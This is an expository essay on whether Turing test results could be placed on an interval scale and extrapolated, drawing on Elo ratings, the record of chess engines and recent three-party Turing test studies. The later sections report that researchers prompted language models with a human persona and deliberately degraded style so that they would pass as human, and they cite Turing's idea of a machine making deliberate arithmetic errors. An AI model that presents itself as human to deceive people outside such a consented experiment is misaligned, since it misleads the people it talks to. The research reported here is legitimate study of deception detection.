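# Can the Turing test measure machine intelligence well enough to extrapolate progress?

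## The Turing test, and what a measure needs before it can be extrapolated

The Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human being. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game", to replace the question of whether machines can think, and it is still the best-known test of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the argument since then has been about what passing would mean. A less familiar question is whether results from different years can be put on one scale and the trend extended into the future, as people do with chess players' ratings. The answer depends on what Turing described and on what any measure needs before a trend in it is meaningful.

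### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) first describes a game played by a man, a woman and an interrogator, with no machine involved. The interrogator sits in another room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and questions both to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about his hair, he might describe a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though saying that she is the woman doesn't help, since the man can say the same. They answer by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't hear their voices.

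Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator will now "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman played. Most people since have taken the new game to be simply a contest between a machine and a human, each claiming to be the human. Turing called the hidden players witnesses. In this three-party test, the interrogator judges a human and a machine side by side. In the two-party test, which Turing described in a 1952 radio discussion, the interrogator judges one witness alone.

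The interrogator can ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines, a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness takes half a minute to answer 105621, which is too low by 100. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because it could lose by being too good at arithmetic.

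### The criterion and the prediction

Turing's criterion compares two error rates. Suppose that interrogators pick wrongly in 40 of every 100 games between a man and a woman. A machine then does well if interrogators pick wrongly at least 40 times in 100 when it plays. The 40 is only an example, and someone has to run the man-woman game to find the actual rate. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosopher Jack Copeland in counting a machine as passing if it meets this criterion.

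Readers have long confused Turing's criterion with a forecast he made a few pages later. He wrote that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (about 125 megabytes) so that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning, and so would be wrong at least 30% of the time. Turing was predicting what engineers would achieve by about 2000, and he nowhere calls the figure a pass mark. The organisers of a 2014 competition at the University of Reading nevertheless used it as one when they announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Temtsin and colleagues call that a misinterpretation.

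Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, say Turing suggested five minutes as the length of the test, but Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, points out that he did not specify a duration or a number of rounds. Proudfoot seems to be right, since the five minutes come from his forecast. She also reports that in 1952 Turing expected it to take at least 100 years for a machine to pass the unrestricted test. The two predictions fit together well enough if Turing saw fooling an average person three times in ten, in a short chat, as only a step towards passing the unrestricted test.

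Turing's forecast is more useful for finding a trend than his yes-or-no criterion, because it specifies an accuracy, a duration, a type of interrogator and a date, which together make a point on a graph. Turing also considered a way to get more such points, which was to use a number of interrogators and compile statistics on how often they were right. He put the idea aside because he wanted to know whether any imaginable computer could do well, not whether the computers of 1950 could.

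### Why people want a measure they can extend

People who plan around AI want to know what it will be able to do in five or ten years. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, gives forecasting as one reason to make AI measurement more rigorous, since good measures might let researchers notice a new ability early and revise their estimates of risk. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, projects in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, "if recent trends hold".

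Extrapolation requires a trend, and ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a score at the end) supply poor ones because systems soon get nearly everything right and researchers move on to a harder set. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the scores of the AIs of 2035 on a benchmark hard enough for them, because nobody has built one yet. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) instead uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

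The standard comparison is chess, where Elo ratings measure playing strength and predict results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% in games between them. In a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ed Felten showed that the ratings of chess programs stayed close to a straight line for more than 30 years, starting in the 1980s.

### Order and distance

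A straight line on a graph is meaningful only if the scale on its vertical axis is meaningful. The usual terms for types of scale come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). An ordinal scale only ranks things, while on an interval scale equal gaps also represent equal differences in what is being measured.

The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal, meaning it ranks ten materials by which scratches which. *hard headedness* (2014) compares these ranks with measurements in finer units, which put topaz (rank 8) at 200, corundum (9) at 400 and diamond (10) at 1500. A single step in rank is therefore a difference of 1 unit between talc and gypsum, at the bottom of the scale, 200 between topaz and corundum, and 1100 between corundum and diamond.

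Perrier formally distinguishes ordinal from interval scales by which transformations preserve the information in the numbers. An ordinal scale allows any strictly increasing function, while an interval scale allows only *ax* + *b*, with *a* above zero. Suppose the best system scores 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years. If the scale is ordinal, the scores can be squared to give 100, 400 and 900. Their order is the same, but the equal gains of 10 become gains of 300 and 500, so progress seems to accelerate. Taking square roots instead gives about 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, and progress seems to slow down. If the numbers are degrees Celsius, which is an interval scale, converting them to Fahrenheit gives 50, 68 and 86, and the two gaps are still equal.

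Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that showing AI progress to be exponential, or stalling, requires an interval scale of capability, and that no such scale exists. Better statistics may not solve this problem. Some researchers use models to estimate a hidden ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, but *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports the objection that any order-preserving change to the estimated abilities gives an equally valid model.

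Felten faced the same difficulty with chess. Exponentiating every Elo rating produces numbers that predict exactly the same results, but turns the straight line into an exponential curve. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he argued that Elo is the more natural measure because chess officials had adopted it, and spaced their classes of player evenly along it, long before anyone used it to argue about AI. That is a good reason to keep the convention, but it does not show that equal differences in rating are equal differences in skill. When a reader objected that the ratings only give an ordering of players, Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess.

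Not every statistician accepts Stevens's categories. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that current use of the categories ignores both early criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. But the difficulty remains even without the categories. If an equally good choice of numbers would make steady progress appear to accelerate, the numbers alone cannot support a forecast of its speed.

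### Five requirements

Equal gaps are one of five things a measure needs before it is worth extrapolating. The others are many possible values, an instrument that does not drift, room to score above the best current system, and a link to the ability one cares about. Much of this already appears in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), whose longer list of requirements for intelligence tests includes validity, a numerical result, a wide range and freedom from periodic revision. The list does not include equal gaps, which are not needed for ranking systems.

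A measure first needs many possible values, because otherwise there is hardly anything to plot. Someone who listens for a kettle to click off hears the same silence at 20 degrees and at 95, so they can't predict the click, but with a thermometer in the water they could predict it easily. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) argues that pass-or-fail tests in general are uninformative about how well a system does. Proudfoot argues in the Turing test's defence that it is not strictly all-or-nothing, because changing the age or linguistic ability of the human witness can make the machine's task easier or harder, though she adds that nobody knows whether this would help scientists get from simple chatbots to human-level AI. Repeating the game also gives a finer measure, since each game ends in a right or a wrong verdict but the share of wrong verdicts in 100 games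 can take 101 values.

Order alone is not enough for extrapolation. Houses are numbered in order along a street, but their numbers don't give the distance between them. Similarly, a rise in wrong verdicts from 10% to 20% may not require the same improvement in the machine as a rise from 40% to 50%.

Drift is a change in the instrument that alters the readings when the thing measured has not changed. As the spring in a bathroom scale weakens, its owner appears to put on weight. In a Turing test, the instrument is a human judge. Legg and Hutter mention a human witness who failed because a judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare, and a judge with other expectations might have decided otherwise. Jones and Bergen expect the results to change, perhaps quickly, as people revise their ideas of what machines are like, so an unchanged chatbot could do worse each year.

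A measure also needs headroom. A height chart that stops at 150 centimetres gives every taller child the same mark. The Turing test has a ceiling because a machine that calculates or remembers far better than people must hide this to win. Scores can still exceed chance, and Jones and Bergen report that interrogators picked one model as the human in 73% of games. But such a score means that the machine was more convincing than the people beside it, not that it was more capable. *The Turing Ratio* (2003) makes the wider point that the test is of limited use for anything far above or below human performance. Replacing an outgrown benchmark with a harder one is not a simple fix, because the human results on the old one then lose much of their use, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) observes.

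A measure must also stay linked to the ability it stands for. A person at a window can judge the rain by counting umbrellas, but if a nearby shop starts giving umbrellas away, the count no longer tracks the rain, however exact it is. *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes chess as a stand-in for reasoning and the Turing test as a stand-in for human thinking in general, and argues that such stand-ins tend to prove unexpectedly easier for machines than the original question. Turing claimed that a machine that does well can think, but he allowed that one that does badly may also think, in a way very different from a man's. Similarly, a man who tried to pass for a computer would be given away at once by his arithmetic, though he can think. A run of low scores is therefore weak evidence of low ability.

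### Three meanings of "smooth"

People who want to extrapolate often ask for a smooth measure, but "smooth" can mean three different things. It can mean that the score has many possible values and changes a little when a system improves a little. It can mean that the scale has equal intervals. Or it can mean that the score rises over the years along a line or some other simple curve.

A measure can have any one of these without the others. Finishing places in a big marathon are finely graded, with thousands of values, but their intervals are unequal, since two minutes may separate the first two runners while a fraction of a second separates places 5,001 and 5,002. A tape marked only at whole metres has equal intervals but almost no grading, so a parent measuring a child with it would see no growth for years and then a sudden jump. A scale with neither property can still show regular growth,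 for example if the best system happens to climb one grade every two years in a five-grade ranking.

A careful designer can try to give an instrument fine grading and equal intervals, but regular growth depends on what is being measured, and it can stop. A parent with a good tape, marked in millimetres, might find that a ten-year-old is 1.4 metres tall and has been growing by a steady 6 centimetres a year. Extrapolating from those measurements would predict a height of 2.6 metres at thirty, which is wrong because people stop growing taller by adulthood.

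## Rating chess players and programs: how Elo works and what its record shows

Chess programs also grew stronger at a steady rate for decades, and in 2018 Ed Felten predicted that the growth would soon stop. Their record is useful for thinking about the Turing test because a single game, which ends in a win, a draw or a loss, is almost as coarse a measure as a judge's verdict. Thousands of games together still yield ratings precise enough to plot. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess player, devised the usual rating method, which needs only two formulas.

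### Predicting a result

The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points when they meet, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae*, a guide from the Irish Chess Union, gives the standard formula. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score in one game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A is rated 1600 and B is rated 1500. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, so E is 1/1.562, or 0.64. A should score about 64 points in a hundred games. That could be 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws, since the formula predicts only the total. Only the gap between the ratings matters, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction.

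The formula is easier to understand when rearranged as odds, E/(1 − E) = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400). A player with a lead of 400 rating points is expected to score ten points for every one her opponent scores. These odds multiply, so if A outscores B by three to one and B outscores C by three to one, A should outscore C by nine to one, which is 90% of the points. Games between A and C can test this prediction. A bare ranking of A above B above C predicts only that A will outscore C, not by how much.

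The exact shape of the curve is a choice. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), calls the scale "arbitrary" in its regulations and uses a printed table instead of the formula. The table also gives 64% for 100 points, and it agrees with the formula for other moderate gaps. They differ at the extremes, where a player who scores 99% is 677 points ahead according to the table and 798 points ahead according to the formula. Large gaps are therefore the least trustworthy part of the scale, because they depend heavily on the assumed curve.

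### Updating the rating

After a game, the player's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

Here S is the actual score (1, ½ or 0) and K sets how far one game can move the rating. With K at 20, A gains 7.2 points if she beats B and loses 12.8 if B beats her. She also loses 2.8 points if they draw, because half a point is less than her expected score of 0.64. If she scores 64% over many games, say with 64 wins and 36 losses, her gains and losses cancel out. If she has improved and now scores 70%, she gains an average of 1.2 points a game at first, and the gap between their ratings grows until it reaches about 147 points, where 70% is the expected score.

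A large K makes a rating respond quickly when a player improves, but also makes it vary more with luck. FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. Because opponents can have different K values, a game can create or destroy points. A newcomer who beats a master may gain four times as many points as the master loses, so the average rating of all players can rise or fall even if nobody plays any better or worse.

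For players below 2650, FIDE also counts any rating gap of more than 400 points as 400. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* explains that ratings therefore do not quite follow the curve at the extremes. According to FIDE's table, a favourite who is 700 points ahead should take 99% of the points, but under this rule she needs only 92% to keep her rating. Such rules may be sensible ways to run a sport, but they make a chess rating partly the product of committee decisions, and anyone extrapolating from decades of ratings has to remember that.

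### Fifty years from beginner to champion

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts human ratings between about 800, for a beginner, and 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Machines entered that range by 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program became the first to play complete games. Its rating of about 800 comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gives no source for it, and another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 around 1950. The record's starting point is therefore little better than a guess, though it seems clear that the first programs played roughly like beginners.

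IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match in 1997. AI Impacts points out that this does not show that Deep Blue deserved the higher rating. Its score of 58% corresponds to a rating lead of about 58 points, but if it had lost just one of the games it won, Kasparov would have won the match by the same margin. A single match, like a single Turing test, is too small a sample to measure ability reliably.

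The Swedish Chess Computer Association produced a much better record by having programs play each other in thousands of games at tournament speed. These were the leaders of its list at the end of selected years:

| Year | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 2138 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | 2418 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | 2607 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 |
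| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3241 |
| 2017 | Komodo 11.01 | 3406 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3573 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.26.3 | 3586 |

In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the best program on the list ran on an ordinary PC and was rated only 2418. In 2006, Rybka reached 2902, the first machine rating above the human record, which was then Kasparov's 2851. From this evidence, AI Impacts concludes that machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman.

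From 1984 to 2020 the top rating rose by an average of 54 points a year, close to the 50 a year that Felten gives in his Princeton CITP post. The rise was uneven, with a gain of 303 points in 2008 and then almost none for five years. Some of the 2008 jump came from faster hardware, because the testers replaced a 1.2 GHz computer with a quad-core machine running at twice the clock speed. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, estimates that chess programs gain 30 to 60 points each time their hardware doubles in power. Four cores at twice the speed give eight times the processing power, which is three doublings and worth perhaps 90 to 180 points. The rest of the jump presumably came from a better program.

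The list therefore measures the combined progress of programs and computers. That is fine for judging how well machines play, but it makes the trend harder to extrapolate, because progress in hardware and software may slow at different times.

### Were machines really ahead in 2006?

Rybka's rating of 2902 is higher than Kasparov's 2851, but this shows that Rybka is stronger only if both ratings are on the same scale. Elo's formula uses only the differences between ratings, so if two groups of players never meet, the ratings can be accurate within each group while the two scales start from different points.

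Ratings of people and programs can be compared only through games between the two groups. The Swedish testers used games against humans to calibrate their list in 2000, when their best program had about 2600 points. Rybka's rating of 2902 six years later depends on a chain of games, from Rybka to older programs and from those programs to people. If the odds did not multiply along the chain quite as the formula predicts, that rating could easily be wrong by more than the 51 points that separated Rybka from Kasparov. The exact year when programs overtook the best human players is therefore uncertain, but programs soon gained a few hundred more points, which put them clearly ahead.

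Making a new link between human and program ratings is much harder now. If the best program is 750 points ahead of the best human, the human should score 1.3%, or one draw in about 38 games. A ten-game match would probably end 10–0 whether the true gap were 600 points or 1,000. FIDE's table treats the gap after a perfect score as "indeterminate" and lists 800 only as a notional figure.

A handicap makes a contest closer. In 2014 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played four games against Stockfish, which was and still is among the strongest programs. In two games he had help from an older version of the program Rybka, and in the other two he had no help but started with an extra pawn. He lost each pair of games 1½–½. To turn such results into a rating, one must first work out how many rating points an extra pawn or a computer assistant is worth.

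Many testers have given up on linking programs' ratings to human ratings. Stefan Pohl runs long matches between versions of Stockfish and publishes the results on his website. Pohl (2026) writes that "human or 'realistic' Elo numbers" no longer exist for programs, and calls his own unit Celo, for computer Elo.

Chess programs may even have raised the human ratings they are compared with. AI Impacts suspects that Carlsen's record rating is higher than it would have been without programs to learn from.

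### A straight line or an exponential curve

Felten used the steady rise in chess ratings to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. In an earlier Princeton CITP post, he pointed out that computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially over these decades, while playing strength grew only linearly. Readers objected that the growth looked linear because of the unit he chose.

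Algebra supports their point. If we replace every rating R with s = 10^(R/400), A's expected score against B becomes s_A/(s_A + s_B). The players rated 1600 and 1500 now have ratings of 10,000 and 5,623, so the stronger player's expected score is 10,000/15,623, or 0.64, as before. Felten calls this alternative ExpElo. It uses the ratio of two ratings where Elo uses the difference, but both give the same expected scores, so no game could favour one system over the other.

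A gain of 50 Elo points a year multiplies a program's ExpElo by about 1.33 a year, doubling it roughly every two years and five months. Over thirty years, the program gains 1,500 Elo points and its ExpElo grows by a factor of about 5,600. The contrast between exponential inputs and linear results disappears, because results measured in ExpElo also grow exponentially. Felten acknowledged that exponentiating any steadily growing measure makes its growth exponential, and that taking logarithms reverses this.

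Felten kept to Elo because it is the established unit in chess, where each of the US Chess Federation's classes of player is 200 points wide. But his argument about an intelligence explosion depends on going from 3200 to 3400 being as great an achievement as going from 1200 to 1400, and convention is not evidence of that.

Sami Liedes, who objected in a comment on the Princeton CITP post that ratings give only an order, concluded that the growth rate of any such number is evidence of nothing. This goes a bit too far. We also know how often players beat each other, and Elo's rule for combining those percentages makes testable predictions. Equal gaps in Elo mean equal odds of taking a point. But Liedes is right about the question Felten cared about, because equal odds need not mean equal differences in skill, let alone in intelligence.

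Felten replied that other tasks at least have a natural measure, such as the share of pictures that an image recognition system gets wrong, but I doubt this helps much.

A fall in errors from 2% to 1% can be described as a gain of one percentage point or as a halving. Another commenter asked whether a student who gets 75% in a maths test is 50% better at maths than one who gets 50%, and it is hard to say what "50% better at maths" would mean.

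### A ceiling at perfect play

Felten's other argument does not depend on the unit. If the best rating stops changing in Elo, it also stops changing in ExpElo and any other unit that ranks the players in the same order. He expected the best rating to stop changing because every chess position has at least one best move, one that leads to the best result the player can force, and nobody can do better than to play such a move every time.

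Felten estimates how far a very good player can be from perfection by imagining Alice, who makes a mistake on 1% of her moves in games of fifty moves. She averages one mistake every two games, so he supposes that she plays half her games without any. In those games she does as well as a perfect opponent and scores half the points. Even if she loses all the others, she scores 25% overall. By Elo's formula, a 25% score means a gap of 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points. Felten rounds this up to 200, so Alice is at most 200 points below the highest possible rating.

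His calculation slightly understates Alice's score. If her mistakes fall at random, some games will contain two or three, leaving about 60% of games (0.99^50) with none. She then scores at least 30%, so the gap is at most 145 points, which strengthens the conclusion.

The computer scientist Ken Regan and others had studied how often top programs make mistakes, and Regan's work suggested that Elo ratings have a ceiling of around 3600. In 2018 Felten put Stockfish at about 3400 and AlphaZero, a new Google DeepMind program that had taught itself chess, at perhaps 3500. A player 100 points below the ceiling should score 36% of the points against a perfect opponent. If it loses whenever it errs and draws otherwise, it plays 72% of its games without a mistake. Felten reasoned that growth of 50 points a year could last only a couple more years.

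The existence of a ceiling is hard to dispute, but its height is uncertain. AI Impacts wrote two years later that it knew of no particular upper bound. One of Felten's commenters, an International Master in correspondence chess, thought that AlphaZero's new style of play had refuted the belief that programs were nearly perfect. He proposed testing programs on positions with seven or fewer pieces, for which computers have already worked out the best play. The programs would play without access to the answers, and testers would count their mistakes. This would compare programs with perfect play and need no pool of opponents, although a program might be nearly perfect with seven pieces and much less so with thirty-two.

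### Did the ratings level off?

The ratings on the Swedish list closely fit Felten's prediction. The top rating was 3406 at the end of 2017, just before he wrote, and 3573 at the end of 2020. It rose only 13 points over the next three years, to 3586, and then the association stopped publishing the list. The growth lasted about a year longer than he expected and ended just below 3600.

Two things should temper the praise. First, three flat years don't prove there is a ceiling, because the same list had also been flat from 2008 to 2013, when nobody was near perfect play, and had then climbed by more than 300 points. Second, programs now have ratings far above 3600 on other lists. Pohl gives 3905 to Stockfish 19, released in September 2026. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports 4101 for the program Reckless at Fischer random chess, in which the pieces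 on the back row start in shuffled positions.

Those higher numbers don't refute Felten, because each list has its own zero point. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and rates everything else relative to it. Ratings are only comparable within a single list, and on Pohl's they are still rising. Stockfish 16, from June 2023, has 3811 points, so the program has gained 94 points in a little over three years. That is about 30 a year, slower than the old rate of 50. It gained as much in the last fifteen months of that period as in the two years before.

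The lists disagree largely because of draws. A program that draws 90% of its games against another and wins the rest scores 55%, which puts it only 35 Elo points ahead. If it drew half the games and won the rest, it would be 191 points ahead. As programs approach perfect play, they draw more often and the rating gaps between them shrink. In the blitz list of the volunteer testing group CCRL (2026), about 46% of all games end in draws, but the ten leading programs draw between 75% and 90% of theirs.

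Pohl gets around this by starting games from openings that give White a large advantage, so that White has a real chance to win and Black has to fight for a draw. Of the 39,000 games in his current test, White won 14,231 and Black won 41, but 63% were still draws. The programs play in pairs of games. The Stockfish team also counts pairs, and reports that version 19 wins more than three times as many pairs as it loses against version 18.

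The choice of openings greatly affects the apparent rate of progress. On Pohl's list, Stockfish 18 is 29 points ahead of Stockfish 17. On the hobby list SCCT (2026), which uses what its owner calls strong openings, the gap is 3 points, less than the margin of error. The two testers' conditions probably differ in other ways too, but a forecaster who had only Pohl's list would conclude that progress continues at a decent pace, while one who had only SCCT would conclude that it has stopped.

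Both conclusions can be true, because the best programs now make so few decisive mistakes in ordinary games that a better program can rarely beat them, as Felten predicted. In harder positions they still make mistakes, and newer versions make fewer. Felten's forecast was largely right about ordinary games, but wrong if we take it to mean that chess programs would stop improving. To keep measuring the improvement, testers had to change the test, much as AI researchers do when systems outgrow a benchmark.

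### Ratings change with the company

A rating also depends on who else is in the pool. Yves De Billoëz noticed that his chess program was losing about five points every few months on CCRL's blitz list, although he had not changed its code. In a forum thread on CCRL's August 2025 lists, he first blamed strong newcomers at the top for taking points from everyone below. He then compared the list with an older one and found that ratings below 1600 had mostly fallen, ratings around 2700 had mostly risen, and those above had slipped a little. He could not explain this pattern.

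This kind of drift would also trouble a Turing test, since no one can store a human interrogator from 1990 and use them again. Chess testers can address it by keeping an old program and rerunning it on the same computer, where it will be exactly as strong as it was. On its list for Fischer random chess, CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 in February and 4093 by September, a change within the margin of error.

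Comparing ratings from different lists is riskier. CCRL has warned that its slow and fast lists come from separate databases and are "not comparable to each other". Stockfish 17.1 had 3792 points on CCRL's blitz list in May 2026, while another group of testers, CEGT, had put it at about 3683 the year before. Stockfish 18 has 4093 points at Fischer random chess and 3829 at Chess324, another shuffled variant, in lists that Banks published on the same day. Someone who took an early rating from one list and a later one from another could overstate or understate progress by several years.

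### One narrow skill

Suppose that all these problems were solved and chess had a perfect scale. It would still measure only chess. A commenter on Felten's post who was asked to imagine machines running companies or economies replied that chess is an unusually convenient problem. [the board hides nothing]

 

In chess, both players see the whole position, chance plays no part, and anyone can tell who has won. Few of the jobs people want AI to do have these features.

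Grace noted that machines took about four decades to pass through the human range in chess and about two in backgammon. She suggested that more general AI might also take some time to get from the level of an unskilled worker to that of an AI researcher. But she gave reasons to doubt this comparison. Progress in board games may have come mainly from faster hardware, while progress elsewhere might come from better algorithms or more data. Human thinking may also benefit more from extra computing power than chess programs do. By her very rough calculation, doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points, compared with the 30 to 60 that a program gains from doubling its hardware.

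The chess record can't settle such questions, because a program can gain hundreds of Elo points without becoming able to do anything besides play chess. Turing's imagined interrogator asks the witness for both a sonnet and a move in a chess problem. Stockfish 19 would find the move at once, but it couldn't respond to the request for a sonnet, even to decline it.

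## Running a Turing test: the design choices and the results they give

People who run a Turing test have to make up many of the rules, because Turing did not say, for example, where to find the players or what to pay them. These choices matter a great deal. In recent three-party tests, interrogators identified one large language model in 97% of games and another in only 27%, and the two research teams disagree about whether any machine has passed. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive.

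### One witness or two

A two-party test costs less, but its result depends on how willing interrogators are to answer "human". An interrogator who gives that answer to everyone passes every machine. In a three-party test, she has to choose which of two participants is the human, so a general willingness to answer "human" doesn't help the machine. She can also compare the machine's answers with a real person's, rather than only with what she imagines a person would say.

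The largest two-party test was an online game called "Human or Not?", in which over 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model. According to *Who are you?* (2026), players were right in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against a machine. They must therefore have been right about humans more than 68% of the time, so they probably leaned towards answering "human". Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) that both partners were guessing, so a person could pretend to be a machine to mislead the other player.

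*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) tested the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two settings. Some interrogators chatted with it alone for two minutes. Others had five minutes and two chat windows, one for the model and one for a human who was trying to help them. In this second setting, the interrogator and the human both earned a bonus if the interrogator answered correctly. Accuracy was higher in the second setting, rising from 44% to 71% when the model had a persona prompt (written instructions about what kind of person to pretend to be) and from 68% to 93% when it had none.

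These are big improvements, but Rahimov and colleagues changed the number of witnesses, the time, the pay and the human's task at once, so it isn't clear which change helped. Each group had only 29 to 41 interrogators. In the two-minute setting, the hidden partner was always the model, so an accuracy of 44% means that 56% of people answered "human", and they might have said the same about any partner.

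### Five minutes, fifteen, or no limit

Short games cost little to run, and one participant can play several. Five minutes is customary because Turing used that figure in his forecast. This leaves little time for questioning in a three-party game, where the interrogator has to divide it between two witnesses. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the median conversation had eight messages, or about four from each side.

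Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit. They argue that time pressure may push people towards simpler questions, and that a machine can use up the clock with long answers. Their interrogators took an average of 14 minutes to tell a human from a machine, and 24 minutes to tell a man from a woman. Only four games ended within five minutes. They recommend that experimenters who need to book a room allow at least 44 minutes for the man-woman game.

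### The people in the game

Turing said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines, so Temtsin and colleagues excluded students and staff of computer science and philosophy from the games with a machine. Lay interrogators are the right choice for testing whether a machine can deceive ordinary people, but recruiting the best interrogators available would make more sense for testing whether any detectable difference remains between the machine and humans. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between interrogators' accuracy and their knowledge of language models or use of chatbots, but they did not specifically recruit experts.

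Participants' motivation may also affect the results. Jones and Bergen gave participants a fixed payment or course credit, whatever their verdicts. Rahimov and colleagues think a test should pay for correct answers and begin with a quiz to exclude people who haven't read the instructions. They also object that Jones and Bergen's participants switched between interrogator and witness over eight rounds, which might have confused them. Jones and Bergen report that accuracy rose over the rounds among online participants and did not change significantly among students, although Rahimov and colleagues say it fell. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) mixed the roles further by having 17 people and 19 language models talk in groups in which everyone was both judge and witness.

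The human witness also needs a reason to make an effort, because a bored witness who answers every question with "not sure" makes it much easier for the machine to pass. In Turing's game, the second player tries to help the interrogator. Jones and Bergen told human witnesses to convince the interrogator that they were human, which has nearly the same effect if they try.

### Instructions for the machine

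A language model without instructions would soon fail, because it would say that it was an AI when asked. The tester therefore has to write a prompt, and the machine's result depends partly on how well the tester writes it.

Jones and Bergen used two prompts. In the shorter one, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and recent news. The longer one, which Jones and Bergen (2025) print in full in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an earlier version of their paper, also included a persona. The model was to be a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, doesn't know much about the world and doesn't try very hard to seem human. It was to leave out apostrophes and final full stops, use some slang and keep most replies under five words.

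Their software also delayed each reply to imitate a person reading and typing. The delay was one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character of the reply, 0.03 seconds per character of the message before it, and a random pause for thought. A 20-character answer to a 40-character question would take a little over eight seconds, plus the pause.

Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. They then ran new games with new participants, because reporting the winner's score from the first study would have overstated the machine's performance. They argue that relying on a prompt doesn't invalidate a pass, because every program needs instructions of some kind, and developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. Temtsin and colleagues are more suspicious, because people forgive a teenager for answers they would find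 odd from an adult. They compare the young, sassy character in Jones and Bergen's earlier two-party tests, who was bad at maths, with Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old.

### Jones and Bergen's 1,023 games

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid volunteers. Each interrogator had up to five minutes to question two witnesses and saw both conversations side by side. Interrogators then said which witness they thought was human, how confident they were and why.

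The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human, so random guessing would give 50%. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 more games of fifteen minutes each with 205 new Prolific participants. They used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had since withdrawn.

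| Machine | Students, 5 min | Online, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 55.6% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

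The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although it is far more capable.

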